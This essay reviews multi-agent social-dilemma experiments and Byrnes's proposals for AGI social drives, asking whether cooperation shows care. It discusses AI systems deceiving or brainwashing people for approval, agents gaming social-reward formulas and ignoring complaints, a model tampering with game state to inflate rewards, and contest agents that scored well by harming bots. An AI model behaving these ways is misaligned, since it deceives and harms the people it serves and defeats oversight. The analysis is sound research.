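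They also made two smaller changes. First, each type of agent has its own multiplier on its social weights, so agents with more influence can have a stronger social drive. Second, an agent no longer knows everyone's trace at all times. It learns the traces of agents it can see, and those agents pass on their latest estimates for the rest. This is more realistic, but it still relies on neighbours reporting their own traces accurately.

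With all three changes, inequity-averse agents in the unequal-reward version of Coins learned to take only coins of their own colour. In Harvest, the low-reward agents went back to harvesting and no longer singled out the high-reward ones. The results are averages over ten training runs, but the comparisons apply all the changes at once, so they don't show which one mattered most. The multipliers also don't always follow the stated principle. In Harvest, the high-reward and wide-beam agents had social weights 1.5 times those of the others. In Coins, the agent that could control which colour appeared had a lower multiplier than its ordinary partner (8 versus 13.5 under inequity aversion).

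The corrected scale is better for comparing people, because doubling all of Ben's rewards would no longer change his score. But using it means assuming that the distance from worst to best matters equally for everyone. Someone whose life has ranged from comfortable to luxurious and someone whose life has ranged from agonising to bearable would both score 0.5 at the midpoint of their own range. That may be a reasonable way to judge who is cooperating, which was the researchers' aim, but it would be a poor way for an AGI to decide whom to help.

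### A player that nobody can punish

Agents in Harvest often hold back because someone might shoot or fine them. Most experiments give every player the same weapon. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) varied which neighbours each agent cared about. This changed how often agents fired in Harvest and cleaned in Cleanup, but all the agents could fine one another under the usual rules.

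Such fines make deterrence easy. If the last apple in a patch is worth 1 to a selfish agent and a fine takes away 50, the agent should leave the apple whenever the chance of a fine is above 2%. An agent that the others couldn't fine would not have this reason to hold back. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, where one envious agent restrained four selfish ones, a selfish agent with such immunity would presumably have gone on overharvesting.

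The wide-beam agents in *Fairness over Equality* give some evidence about unequal power. When all the agents were selfish, those with wider beams were better at removing others. Inequity aversion made the group more peaceful and productive but increased the difference between the two types. The corrected version, which gave the wide-beam agents a stronger social drive, made that difference small. However, the wide-beam agents were still vulnerable to everyone else's beams, so deterrence never disappeared.

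A sufficiently powerful AGI would have little to fear from anyone. Sympathy Reward might still work, since another person's pain can feel bad whether or not anyone is watching. Approval Reward is more worrying because it depends on what people think, and a powerful AGI could deceive them or alter their minds. Byrnes changed his mind about this problem repeatedly over a long time, and he presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

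The pessimist points out that Approval Reward makes people want prestige. A superintelligence that wanted human admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then modify their brains so they could adore it more. Even honesty may depend on fear of being caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed, but only because it's at least slightly plausible that he would be caught. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would detect. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people who are roughly equal in power and can therefore shame one another.

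The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride, which doesn't require a real audience. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them. Byrnes himself worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it. He cares about being honest and correct because these are part of his self-image.

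The pessimist doubts that pride lasts without occasional contact with real approval and disapproval, because people often start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He had great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need regular contact with others' reactions, programmers might be able to adjust whatever mechanism creates that need in an AGI. The pessimist suspects that the need has deeper causes, and they leave the question open.

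Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they don't arise automatically. Much depends on how the AGI comes to take pride in something. If it starts from wanting one person's approval, it may learn to get it by any available means. That person will sometimes approve of things other than honesty, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. This is one reason Byrnes prefers his idea of developing pride in honesty from an innate dislike of confusion, though he is still unsure how that process works in people.

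The evidence on both sides is mostly introspection and anecdote. The people in the optimist's examples developed their pride while others could still catch and shame them, so the examples suggest that pride can outlast deterrence but don't show that it can develop without it. Programmers might try to copy this sequence by forming an AGI's character while it is still weak. They would then have to hope that its pride lasted once nobody could correct it, which the pessimist doubts.

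### Learners that plan ahead

Most agents in social dilemma experiments are small, model-free networks. They learn which actions tend to lead to reward, but they don't predict the consequences of a plan before trying it. Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes conceives it, would be model-based, meaning it would learn how the world works and use that knowledge to compare plans.

Better planning can make an extra reward unnecessary. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but they also tried rewarding it for actions it hadn't taken recently, which made it explore more systematically. This bonus helped birds that could plan only a few steps ahead, sometimes as much as planning two steps further would have.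 For a bird that could plan eight steps ahead, enough to find a path to any worm, no extra reward could improve on a reward for eating alone.

Abilities other than planning also matter. In another of their experiments, the bird could plan almost without limit but couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's location. When rewarded only for eating, it ate almost nothing. The best reward gave exploration nearly seven times the weight of eating, and the bird then ate a worm about every 13 steps. A bird that could also keep track of where it had already looked ate one about every nine steps.

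Sorg and colleagues chose the best bonus separately for each kind of bird, so they didn't test what happens when a strong planner gets a bonus meant for a weak one. This would probably do harm, because a bird that could see every worm but had a large reward for exploring might wander around instead of heading straight for food.

By analogy, a planner may not need the early warning that social rewards seem to give weak learners. But social rewards also change which choice is best for an agent, which planning can't do, so a selfish agent with perfect foresight would still leave the cleaning to others.

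Recent experiments with language models fit this distinction. *OpenSocialJax* lets agents play the same map five times and carry notes from one attempt to the next. They see only their own rewards, with no added social term. In Harvest, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents correctly worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. Their orchards lasted much longer than any other team's, and longest on the second attempt. From the third attempt on, experience with one another made the agents greedier, as almost all of them concluded that restraint didn't benefit them because others would strip the trees anyway.

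In teams of five different models, the Claude agent kept cleaning the river in Cleanup but earned far less than it had in all-Claude teams. The models that cleaned least gained the most. In Harvest, the Claude agent gave up on restraint and noted, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

Planning is much more successful when the agents don't have separate interests. The best language-model strategies for Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* earned 2.75 per step, while a simple model-free learner with extra rewards for cooperating lost 0.16. But a single program controlled all ten agents. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, which uses the same arrangement, treats the resulting cooperation as joint optimisation rather than something individually rational agents would settle on.

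Better reasoning doesn't always make agents more selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common pool, which grew by 60% before its members shared it equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while models trained to reason at length contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. But when o3-mini, one of the reasoning models, was run with more reasoning effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6.

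By 2026 the contrast had disappeared in one-off games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all six models they tested defected in single-round dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. The models had selfish goals, which defecting usually served best. They cooperated much more when they could sign contracts that moved payments between players, or let a mediator act for them. Models that can work out their own interests therefore respond to changes in the rules, but these results are little evidence of how they would act if given a social reward.

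The effect of longer memory also varies by model. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, however many rounds it was shown.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) comes closer to giving a language model a social drive. The study trained GPT-4o on example choices generated from a utility function with a moral term. A fairly small set of examples changed the model's behaviour substantially, though its actions didn't always match its stated beliefs. But the model learned to imitate choices and never had to search for ways to maximise the moral term.

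### Finding ways around the formula

An agent that does search may find a way to raise its social reward without helping anyone. Suppose agents have the corrected version of guilt from *Fairness over Equality* and can fine one another 50. A neighbour's trace has ranged from 0 to 10 and is now 0, so the neighbour scores 0 and a richer agent incurs a large guilt penalty. If the richer agent fines the neighbour once, the bottom of the neighbour's range falls to −50. When the neighbour's trace returns to 0, its score is 50/60, or about 0.83, so most of the guilt penalty is gone even though the neighbour is as hungry as before.

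This is a made-up case, and a small model-free network would be unlikely to learn the trick because the benefit comes well after the fine. A planner that could predict its own future rewards might work it out in advance.

Sympathy Reward could have a similar problem on a much larger scale. Byrnes expects that, without a counterweight, it would make a superintelligence ruthlessly maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. A weak agent with the same drive might seem kind, because the most it could do to give people pleasure would be to make them lunch or tell them a joke.

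In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this worry for a fixed reward that depends on outcomes and only approximates what its designer wants. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and do little harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward will rearrange the world into something almost certainly terrible. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent maximising an approximate reward also causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and can produce good results. A social reward could therefore work well in every agent weak enough to test and still be dangerous in a stronger one.

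The proof assumes an agent that maximises its reward, but a brain-like AGI would act on learned desires, which might not match that reward. The proof also doesn't cover rewards for actions themselves rather than their outcomes, so it doesn't rule out Byrnes's hope that pride in acting well could restrain an AGI.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* reports a small example of a capable model getting around the rules of a social dilemma. The ordinary experiments showed no cheating, but when prompted to look for exploits, Claude Opus 4.6 found five ways to tamper with the game's internal state, some of which raised the reward by up to 59 times. The measured social outcomes also improved, so checking them wouldn't have exposed the cheating.

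Lowering the weight on a social reward might limit such behaviour. Byrnes's optimist argues that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some range in between should be useful. The pessimist answers that this doesn't help much if we don't know where the range is. The range may also shift as the AGI becomes more capable, since a weight that gets a weak agent to help could make a strong one take over people's lives for their own good.

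## Why cooperation does not show care

If an AGI treats people well only because it might be caught doing otherwise, it doesn't care about them, even if it behaves perfectly for years. The agents in the games may not care about each other either. Researchers say these agents cooperate when their behavior raises the group's joint returns, whereas caring about someone means wanting them to fare well for their own sake. Collective return is therefore a fairly good measure of cooperation, but not of care.

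Psychologists have long argued over whether even people care in this sense. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson asks whether another person's welfare can be our ultimate goal, meaning one we pursue for its own sake. He thinks it can, contrary to the traditional view, expressed by La Rochefoucauld, that even the most disinterested love is a bargain from which we hope to gain.

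An agent can cooperate without wanting anything for others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention a flaw in scoring Harvest by joint returns, the usual measure. Sometimes one agent never learns to collect apples, and its group gets a very high total because one fewer agent is depleting the supply. Judged by joint returns alone, that agent would count as an excellent cooperator, although it had only failed to learn the task. They discarded such runs.

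Even a competent agent can clean the river in Cleanup for very different reasons:

| Motive | What the agent gets from cleaning | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Other agents' meals, which it finds rewarding | When clean water no longer feeds anyone |
| Relief | A smaller guilt penalty | When it finds an easier way to reduce the penalty |
| Fear | Fewer fines | When nobody can fine it |
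| Unrelated reward | Something that happens to come with cleaning | When that reward is easier to get elsewhere |

In an ordinary episode, all four agents would walk to the river and clean it. Hand-written social rewards have already produced examples of the first three motives, including the selfish harvesters that held back because an envious neighbour fined them, but the fourth is less familiar.

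### A reward for influence

Jaques and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for changing what other agents do. For agent k, the reward is

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) )

The first term in the brackets is the set of probabilities for agent j's next action in situation s, given what k has just done. The second is the average of those probabilities over everything k might have done instead. D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical.

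If a neighbour would, on average, turn left or right equally often, and agent k's move raises the chance of a left turn to 90%, k receives a reward of about 0.37. The reward is the same whether k led the neighbour to apples or blocked the way to them, because the formula does not measure how the neighbour fares.

Yet the influence reward produced cooperation. In both Cleanup and Harvest, groups with the reward had higher collective returns than groups without it. They also beat the earlier results for inequity aversion, which Jaques and colleagues put at 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. In one version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions by watching them. It needed no privileged access to their rewards, but only because the formula for the influence reward leaves out their welfare.

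In one Cleanup group, the agent with the influence reward moved only when going after an apple, so a neighbour with a different view of the map could learn from its movements whether apples had grown. An observer might have thought the agent was considerately pointing out food.

Jaques and colleagues also built a small test in which one agent starts trapped in a box. The other can eat from an endless supply of apples or open the box. Ordinary selfish agents never opened it. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and both agents could then eat.

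The agent would have received the same influence reward for this apparent rescue even if there had been nothing to eat outside, as long as its partner's behaviour changed by the same amount. Jaques and colleagues intended the test to check that the influence reward worked, and it did. They acknowledge that an agent may also be able to influence others in uncooperative ways.

The researchers think messages are safer, because a listener can ignore a message that doesn't help it. In another experiment, agents could send one another symbols, and the influence reward trained the part of each network that chose them. Agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, so the messages probably contained useful information. In the version that did best in Cleanup, the part that chose the messages received no reward for apples, even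 those the sender collected.

The agents rewarded for influencing their neighbours had a reason to send reliable messages, since an agent that misled its neighbours would lose its influence over them. Jaques and colleagues point out that this may not hold when agents meet only once. An AGI with such a reward might tell people the truth as long as they could learn to ignore it if it lied. That would be useful, but it would not show that the AGI cared about them.

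### Obeying a pointless rule

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied agents that follow rules because other agents punish violations. Eight agents at a time collect berries of 24 colours, and each berry gives a reward of 4. One colour is poisonous, and a hundred steps after an agent eats a berry of that colour, every further berry it eats gives a reward of only 1. The delay makes the cause hard to learn, and agents without any rule never learned to avoid the poison.

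The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that eats one is marked by a colour change that the others can see but it can't. Any agent can fire a punishing beam, and a hit reduces the target's reward by 35 and the user's by 20. But if the target is marked as a rule-breaker, the user also receives 35, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.

The agents first learned to stop punishing unmarked agents, because that only lost them reward. They then became better at catching rule-breakers, and after that they ate fewer taboo berries. A selfish agent should leave a 4-point berry alone if the chance of a 35-point punishment is above about 11%. If there are plenty of other berries around, an even smaller chance should be enough.

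In a third condition, the researchers added a "silly rule" that also made one harmless berry taboo. These groups ate fewer poisonous berries than groups with only the useful rule, some of which relapsed into punishing at random. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that the extra rule gives agents more practice at enforcing rules in general. The silly rule raised collective return only in the middle of training, partly because every justified punishment still reduced the group's total return by 20.

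The silly rule against eating a harmless berry is also a good control for care, though Köster and colleagues didn't design it as one. Agents that eat the harmless berry get the same mark as agents that eat the poisonous one, and punishing either brings the same 15 points, so punishers have no reason to treat the two differently. Punishing an agent for eating the poisonous berry therefore isn't evidence of care, even though the poison harms only the eater and the punishment seems to protect its health. The agents that obey have the same reason to avoid both berries, and Köster and colleagues stress that they didn't have to build in any preference for following rules.

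*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far someone follows a norm for its own sake by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. Köster and colleagues didn't report what trained agents do once punishment stops. A taboo berry gives the same reward when eaten as any other berry, so agents that continued to learn would presumably go back to eating the harmless taboo berry.

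### Giving apples away

The closest thing to a test of care in this literature is a set of three small games in the appendix to the inequity aversion paper by Hughes and colleagues. They are based on the Dictator game, in which a person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Most people give between 10% and 50%. In the video-game versions, two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

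| Game | Starting apples | What the button does | Which agents pressed it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All in the left room | Sends the left agent's uneaten apples to the right room | Guilty agents |
| Give | Twice as many on the left | Lets the left agent add apples to the right room without losing any | Guilty agents |
| Take | Twice as many on the left | Lets the right agent remove the left agent's uneaten apples | Envious agents |

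Selfish agents had no reason to press any of the buttons, and they didn't. The most striking result came from the Dictate game, where the guilty agents gave apples away even though this could only reduce their own extrinsic reward. The box experiment involved no comparable sacrifice because its apples never ran out.

The guilty agents' sacrifice is not proof of care, because they gave up apples and not the reward they were learning to maximise. Suppose there are ten apples, and an agent's total guilt penalty is 1.25 for each apple it is ahead. Ignoring the order in which the agents eat, an agent that keeps all ten gets 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, while one that eats five and sends five gets 5. Sharing gives an agent five fewer apples but 7.5 more total reward.

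If the left agent had a second button that switched off its guilt penalty, it could press that button, eat all ten apples and get 10, twice what it gets by sharing. Hughes and colleagues' games had no such button, so we can't tell from them whether an agent wants its neighbour to eat or wants its penalty to stop.

The Take game gives another reason to doubt that these agents cared. The envious agents destroyed apples they couldn't have eaten, because doing so also narrowed the gap between them and other agents. In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup, the strongly guilty agents stopped eating, which kept them from getting ahead but gave nobody else more to eat. A caring agent would have had no reason to stop eating unless someone else benefited.

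Hughes and colleagues wanted to know whether their model reproduced the generosity that people show in the laboratory, and it did. But people in the Dictator game might also give to avoid feeling guilty, so their generosity doesn't necessarily show care either.

### Leaving the room

*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defends the hypothesis that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. The rival explanation is that people help in order to end the distress they feel when they watch someone suffer. Batson's experiments test these explanations by giving people an easier way to end that distress than helping.

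A person might help a victim to end the victim's suffering or to relieve their own distress at seeing it. If they have to keep watching, both explanations predict that they will help, because helping does both. If they can leave, the predictions differ, because leaving would relieve their own distress without ending the victim's suffering.

In the best-known version, which Batson and colleagues published in 1981, female students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks. She was an actress on a recording, and the shocks were fake. After two of the ten planned trials, she was clearly in distress, and the experimenter offered to let each student take the remaining shocks in her place. Half the students knew that if they declined, they would have to watch all ten trials, while the other half could leave after the second.

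The researchers also varied how much the students felt for Elaine, by showing them a questionnaire that made her values and interests seem either like or unlike their own. These are the shares who offered to take her place, with 11 students in each group:

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

The students who felt little for Elaine behaved as though they wanted relief. Most of them helped if they had to keep watching, but most left if they could. Being able to leave easily made no such difference to the students who felt more for her.

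The groups were small, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The argument also has a gap, because a student who left the room would still remember what had happened. A student who felt close to Elaine might have expected to feel guilty all evening, and taking the shocks could have seemed the surest way to avoid that. Similarity might also have led students to see something of themselves in Elaine. The experiment therefore counts against the simplest kind of relief as a motive, getting away from an unpleasant sight, but not against every selfish explanation.

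The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which infants' pupils shrank both when the infants helped someone and when they saw another person help. This suggests that infants want the person to get help and don't just enjoy being the helper. But it doesn't rule out that they want relief from their own distress, which might end no matter who helps.

A guilty agent would pass the infants' test, because its penalty shrinks when anyone feeds its poorer neighbour and it has no special incentive to be the one who helps. But if it had an easy way to stop the penalty while the neighbour stayed hungry, it would have good reason to take it, so it could fail Batson's test.

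### Care that begins with a reward

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argues that human compassion grows from innate rewards. If so, an AGI that a programmer rewards for caring about people could still really care about them, because a rule that excluded care with this origin would also exclude human care.

The objection rests on a confusion between what caused a desire and what the desire is for. According to *Social drives 1*, someone who has often felt good when a friend was happy may come to want the friend's happiness as an end in itself, even though reward produced that desire.

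Desires can conflict with the rewards that shaped them. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that many people avoid addictive drugs, although the brain's reward function would rate taking them as good. Some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, partly rewriting their own rewards to match the lives they want. Similarly, a parent might refuse a pill that would make them indifferent to their child's pain, even though it would bring immediate relief.

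Byrnes also imagines an all-powerful being called Omega, one of whose offers is to destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out. A sceptic could reply that he just doesn't want to feel guilty, since thinking about the aliens would be unpleasant. Omega could test this by offering to erase his memory of the deal too. Someone who wanted only to avoid guilt should then accept, while someone who cared about the aliens should still refuse.

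Most of the games use small, model-free networks. Unless such a network represents its neighbour's welfare separately from its own expected reward, it makes little sense to ask which of the two is its ultimate goal. Care would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to recognise in these learners, so the experiments don't show that social rewards fail to produce it.

Motives that come from reward create a practical problem, because the brain keeps learning. According to *Social drives 1*, the learner soon loses a desire that stops predicting reward. An AGI might start out wanting people to be well and gradually come to want whatever most reliably triggers its social reward. *Reward Function Design* considers stopping this process partway, before the AGI's motives fit the flaws in its reward too closely. But stopping too early causes other problems, and Byrnes has no neat solution.

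### When cooperation is enough

We rely every day on people who may not care about us. A driver who stops at a red light to avoid a fine protects pedestrians just as well as one who stops out of concern for them. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* says that people probably follow norms for a mixture of reasons, some selfish, and that societies work anyway. Similarly, a warehouse robot doesn't need to care about other robots to give way to them.

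Cooperation also has the advantage of being observable. If a system does a narrow job under stable conditions, and its mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, a long record of good behaviour may be all its users need. Asking for care in such cases would add a requirement nobody knows how to check.

Care matters more when conditions change, because each motive in the Cleanup table fails in a different situation. Only benevolence would keep an agent cleaning for as long as cleaning helps anyone. An AGI that became too powerful to punish would no longer fear punishment, and one that understood its own reward well enough might find an easier way to get relief than cooperating. People would then be relying on its motives in the situations where its earlier behaviour was least informative.

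### What care would have to include

Even an AGI that wanted people to be happy could do terrible things to them. Sympathy Reward responds to how others seem to feel, but people want more from life than pleasant feelings. *Social drives 1* gives everyday versions of the heroin-drip problem. Sympathy gives us some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, to rescue someone from a struggle they find meaningful, or to force people into machines that simulate a happy life. Byrnes suggests sympathy also gave people some motive to perform lobotomies.

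Most of us don't do such things, and Byrnes credits Approval Reward, which makes us proud to respect other people's wishes. He worries that this restraint might weaken in an AGI. If the AGI wanted universal bliss but also wanted to follow social norms, it could gradually shift the norms until forced bliss was acceptable. The hopeful reply is that an AGI with enough foresight to do this would also notice the pattern and could disapprove of it. There is no experimental evidence for either side.

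Sympathy can also lead someone to make a friend feel better now in a way that leaves the friend worse off later or harms a third person. It gives people a reason to exaggerate their suffering, because a sympathetic listener will respond to convincing tears even if they are fake.

A designer would then have to decide whom the AGI should care about. Byrnes thinks that human sympathy has no fixed boundary. It can exclude people, as when slave owners were indifferent to slaves' suffering, and it can extend to things that feel nothing, such as teddy bears. He also cites Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. Insects are a harder case because people disagree about whether they feel anything.

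The games avoid this problem because the programmer supplies a list of players. If the programmer left one player off, an agent with the toy formula would be indifferent to it. If the programmer added four scarecrows to a five-player game, the formula would average over eight others instead of four, so each real neighbour's apple would count half as much. Caring about too many things can also hurt people, at least when concern or resources are limited. An AGI would have to make the list itself from what it saw and heard, and could make both mistakes at once.

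Finally, an agent that finds other people's suffering painful has a reason to avoid noticing it. People look away from a beggar or change the channel when the news is bad. Looking away doesn't always help, because in Byrnes's theory the drive also responds to thoughts. Someone who shuts their eyes after seeing a large spider stays afraid because they know it is still there. Similarly, a person can be pained by the illness of a friend in another country. But people can also learn to avoid such thoughts by thinking about something else.

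*Social drives 1* describes subtler ways to escape. People can persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine or doesn't matter much. They can also come to see the sufferer as less than a person, or as an enemy whose pain may even be welcome. Each of these brings relief, so ordinary learning can strengthen the habit. An AGI given a reward meant to produce compassion could therefore learn to dehumanise the people who most needed its help.

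Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He suggests they do so because they like to think of themselves as compassionate and because anxiety pulls them back. He thinks love and a general interest in other people also play a part. A designer who copied only Sympathy Reward would leave out most of what makes people pay attention.

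Agents in the standard games can't avoid a social penalty by looking away, because the simulator gives them everyone's rewards at every step. With the toy formula and w = 0.5, an agent in a two-player game loses 25 points whenever its partner is fined 50, wherever the agent is looking. If the loss applied only when the agent saw the fine, the agent could avoid it by facing the other way. So a formula based on benevolence, like one based on guilt, can reward looking away when the news about others is bad. An AGI running a nursing home might get more social reward if it stopped reading the residents' complaints.

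## Using the games to test a proposed social instinct

A programmer who worries that an agent will look away from bad news can build a game where it can do so. Games suit this kind of test because the programmer can disarm one player, or change how apples grow, without changing anything else. The simulator also records exactly who ate and who cleaned. Most researchers have used this control to find rewards that produce cooperation, but someone testing a proposed instinct would use it to try to make the cooperation fail.

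### Playing with strangers

Agents that train together get used to one another, so their training scores don't show how they would treat anyone else. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, provide a standard way to find out. Their suite has over 50 games, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and over 250 test scenarios. An evaluation has four steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents on a game, by any method and for as long as they like.
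2. They stop the training and place some of these agents, the focal population, in a scenario with bots that the agents have never met.
3. In some scenarios the focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers. In others the bots are the majority, and the focal agents have to fit in.
4. The score is the average return of the focal agents. Researchers rescale it so that 0 is roughly what random play earns, and 1 is roughly what a selfish agent earns after training on that very scenario.

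The designers built some of the bots by training simple behaviours and joining them with short scripts. One bot in Cleanup, for example, cleans only if other players are cleaning.

Agapiou and colleagues tested ordinary selfish learners and prosocial versions that shared their rewards during training. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower, perhaps because shared rewards are harder to learn from. But in Cleanup, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. They also did best in some versions of Harvest and in games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Agapiou and colleagues warn against treating these results as definitive, and they didn't tune the agents carefully.

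The rescaled scores can also mislead. In Coins, where agents hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, every type of agent seemed to do well because random play scored so badly. Videos showed that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots.

More seriously for anyone testing kindness, the main score counts only the focal agents' returns. An agent visiting a group of altruists in Cleanup can score well by eating apples while they clean. Agapiou and colleagues chose this measure because it is easy to interpret across very different games. They suggest also recording how the bots fare, which might indicate how the agents would affect people.

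An agent's training partners can also affect how well it deals with strangers. Madhushani and colleagues trained selfish newcomers against partners with varied social preferences, then tested them in Melting Pot's scenarios. The varied training helped the newcomers deal with strangers in some games, such as the Stag Hunt. It didn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they had learned to defect against everyone and so did poorly with partners that reward cooperation.

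### What the contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest held in 2023 and based on Melting Pot. Teams prepared agents for four games, using 22 public scenarios for practice. The organisers then scored the agents on 51 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using learning agents. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the team's plan for Cleanup. The focal agents line up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners while the others at the wall only harvest. The cleaners may start harvesting if they see enough other players in the river.

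In another game, Territory, players claim walls and can eliminate one another. The winner's agents began by turning and firing in a set pattern. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger and attacked it if it was within reach. Trivedi and colleagues also show two focal agents killing the only bot nearby and then sharing its territory, which would look like excellent cooperation if judged by the score alone.

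In a Cleanup scenario with bots that clean when someone else does, focal agents used a similar trick. They lined up to recognise one another, got the bots to start cleaning, and then ate apples for the rest of the game.

As in these cases, teams with high scores, especially teams that used hand-written rules, often left the bots badly off. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that they should have used several measures of welfare, and that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the practice ones.

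In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined which social abilities the entries had, using labels that marked whether each scenario required, for instance, reciprocity or forgiveness. For each entry, they estimated an ability for each of seven such requirements, and one base rate of success for when a requirement is absent. Their model predicts an entry's score by multiplying seven numbers, using the matching ability for each requirement the scenario has and the base rate for each one it lacks. An entry with a base rate of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5 would have a predicted score of 0.95⁷, or 0.70, in a scenario with none of the requirements, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or 0.37, in one that required only reciprocity.

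The highest-scoring entries had high base rates, so much of their advantage seems to have come from scenarios that didn't require social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Some labels applied to only a few scenarios, so the estimates for those abilities are uncertain. The estimates are also based on the focal agents' own returns, so "reciprocity" here means doing well in scenarios that reward reciprocity, and an agent could score well on it without being fair to anyone.

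A later contest used language-model agents in Concordia, a text-based framework. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) similarly concludes that designers need agents that can adapt to varied social demands without depending on brittle rules of thumb.

### Repeating the main results

Before testing a new social reward, it would help to know how well the old results hold up, but for years outsiders had trouble checking them. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, volunteers had to rebuild Cleanup and Harvest because the original version wasn't open source. Training was also slow. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *SocialJax* that a billion steps of Coins took about 150 hours with one standard set of tools for Melting Pot. Their version runs thousands of games at once on a graphics processor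 and takes less than three hours.

Guo and colleagues used this speed to test the original, ratio-based SVO formula. Some of the collective returns were:

| Game | 0° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0.02 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Harvest (open map) | 80 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Coins | 12 | 160 | 162 | 162 |

This broadly matches McKee and colleagues' results for uniform groups, though Guo and colleagues likewise tuned the strength of the penalty only at 90°. The check also isn't fully independent, because one author works at Google DeepMind and helped create these games.

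They also repeated the experiment in which agents exchange part of their rewards, with less consistent results. In Cleanup, groups did best when another agent's apple counted half as much as an agent's own, as Willis and colleagues had found. In Harvest, Willis and colleagues' groups had reached their best performance at a ratio of about 0.4. In the new version, groups got a return of 283 at a ratio of 0.5 and had to share everything equally to reach 420. The two papers used different maps and training methods, but different teams can't explain the gap because Willis worked on both. A weight that works in one version of Harvest may be too low in another.

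Some of the more independent evidence on inequity aversion comes from papers that compare it with a new method. Mohamed and colleagues found that it helped a lot in Cleanup but failed badly in Harvest. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, it helped slightly in Cleanup and did a little worse than selfishness in Harvest. The large gain from envy that Hughes and colleagues reported in Harvest therefore looks less reliable than the gain from guilt in Cleanup. However, none of these experiments is an exact replication, and the learning algorithms and group sizes differ.

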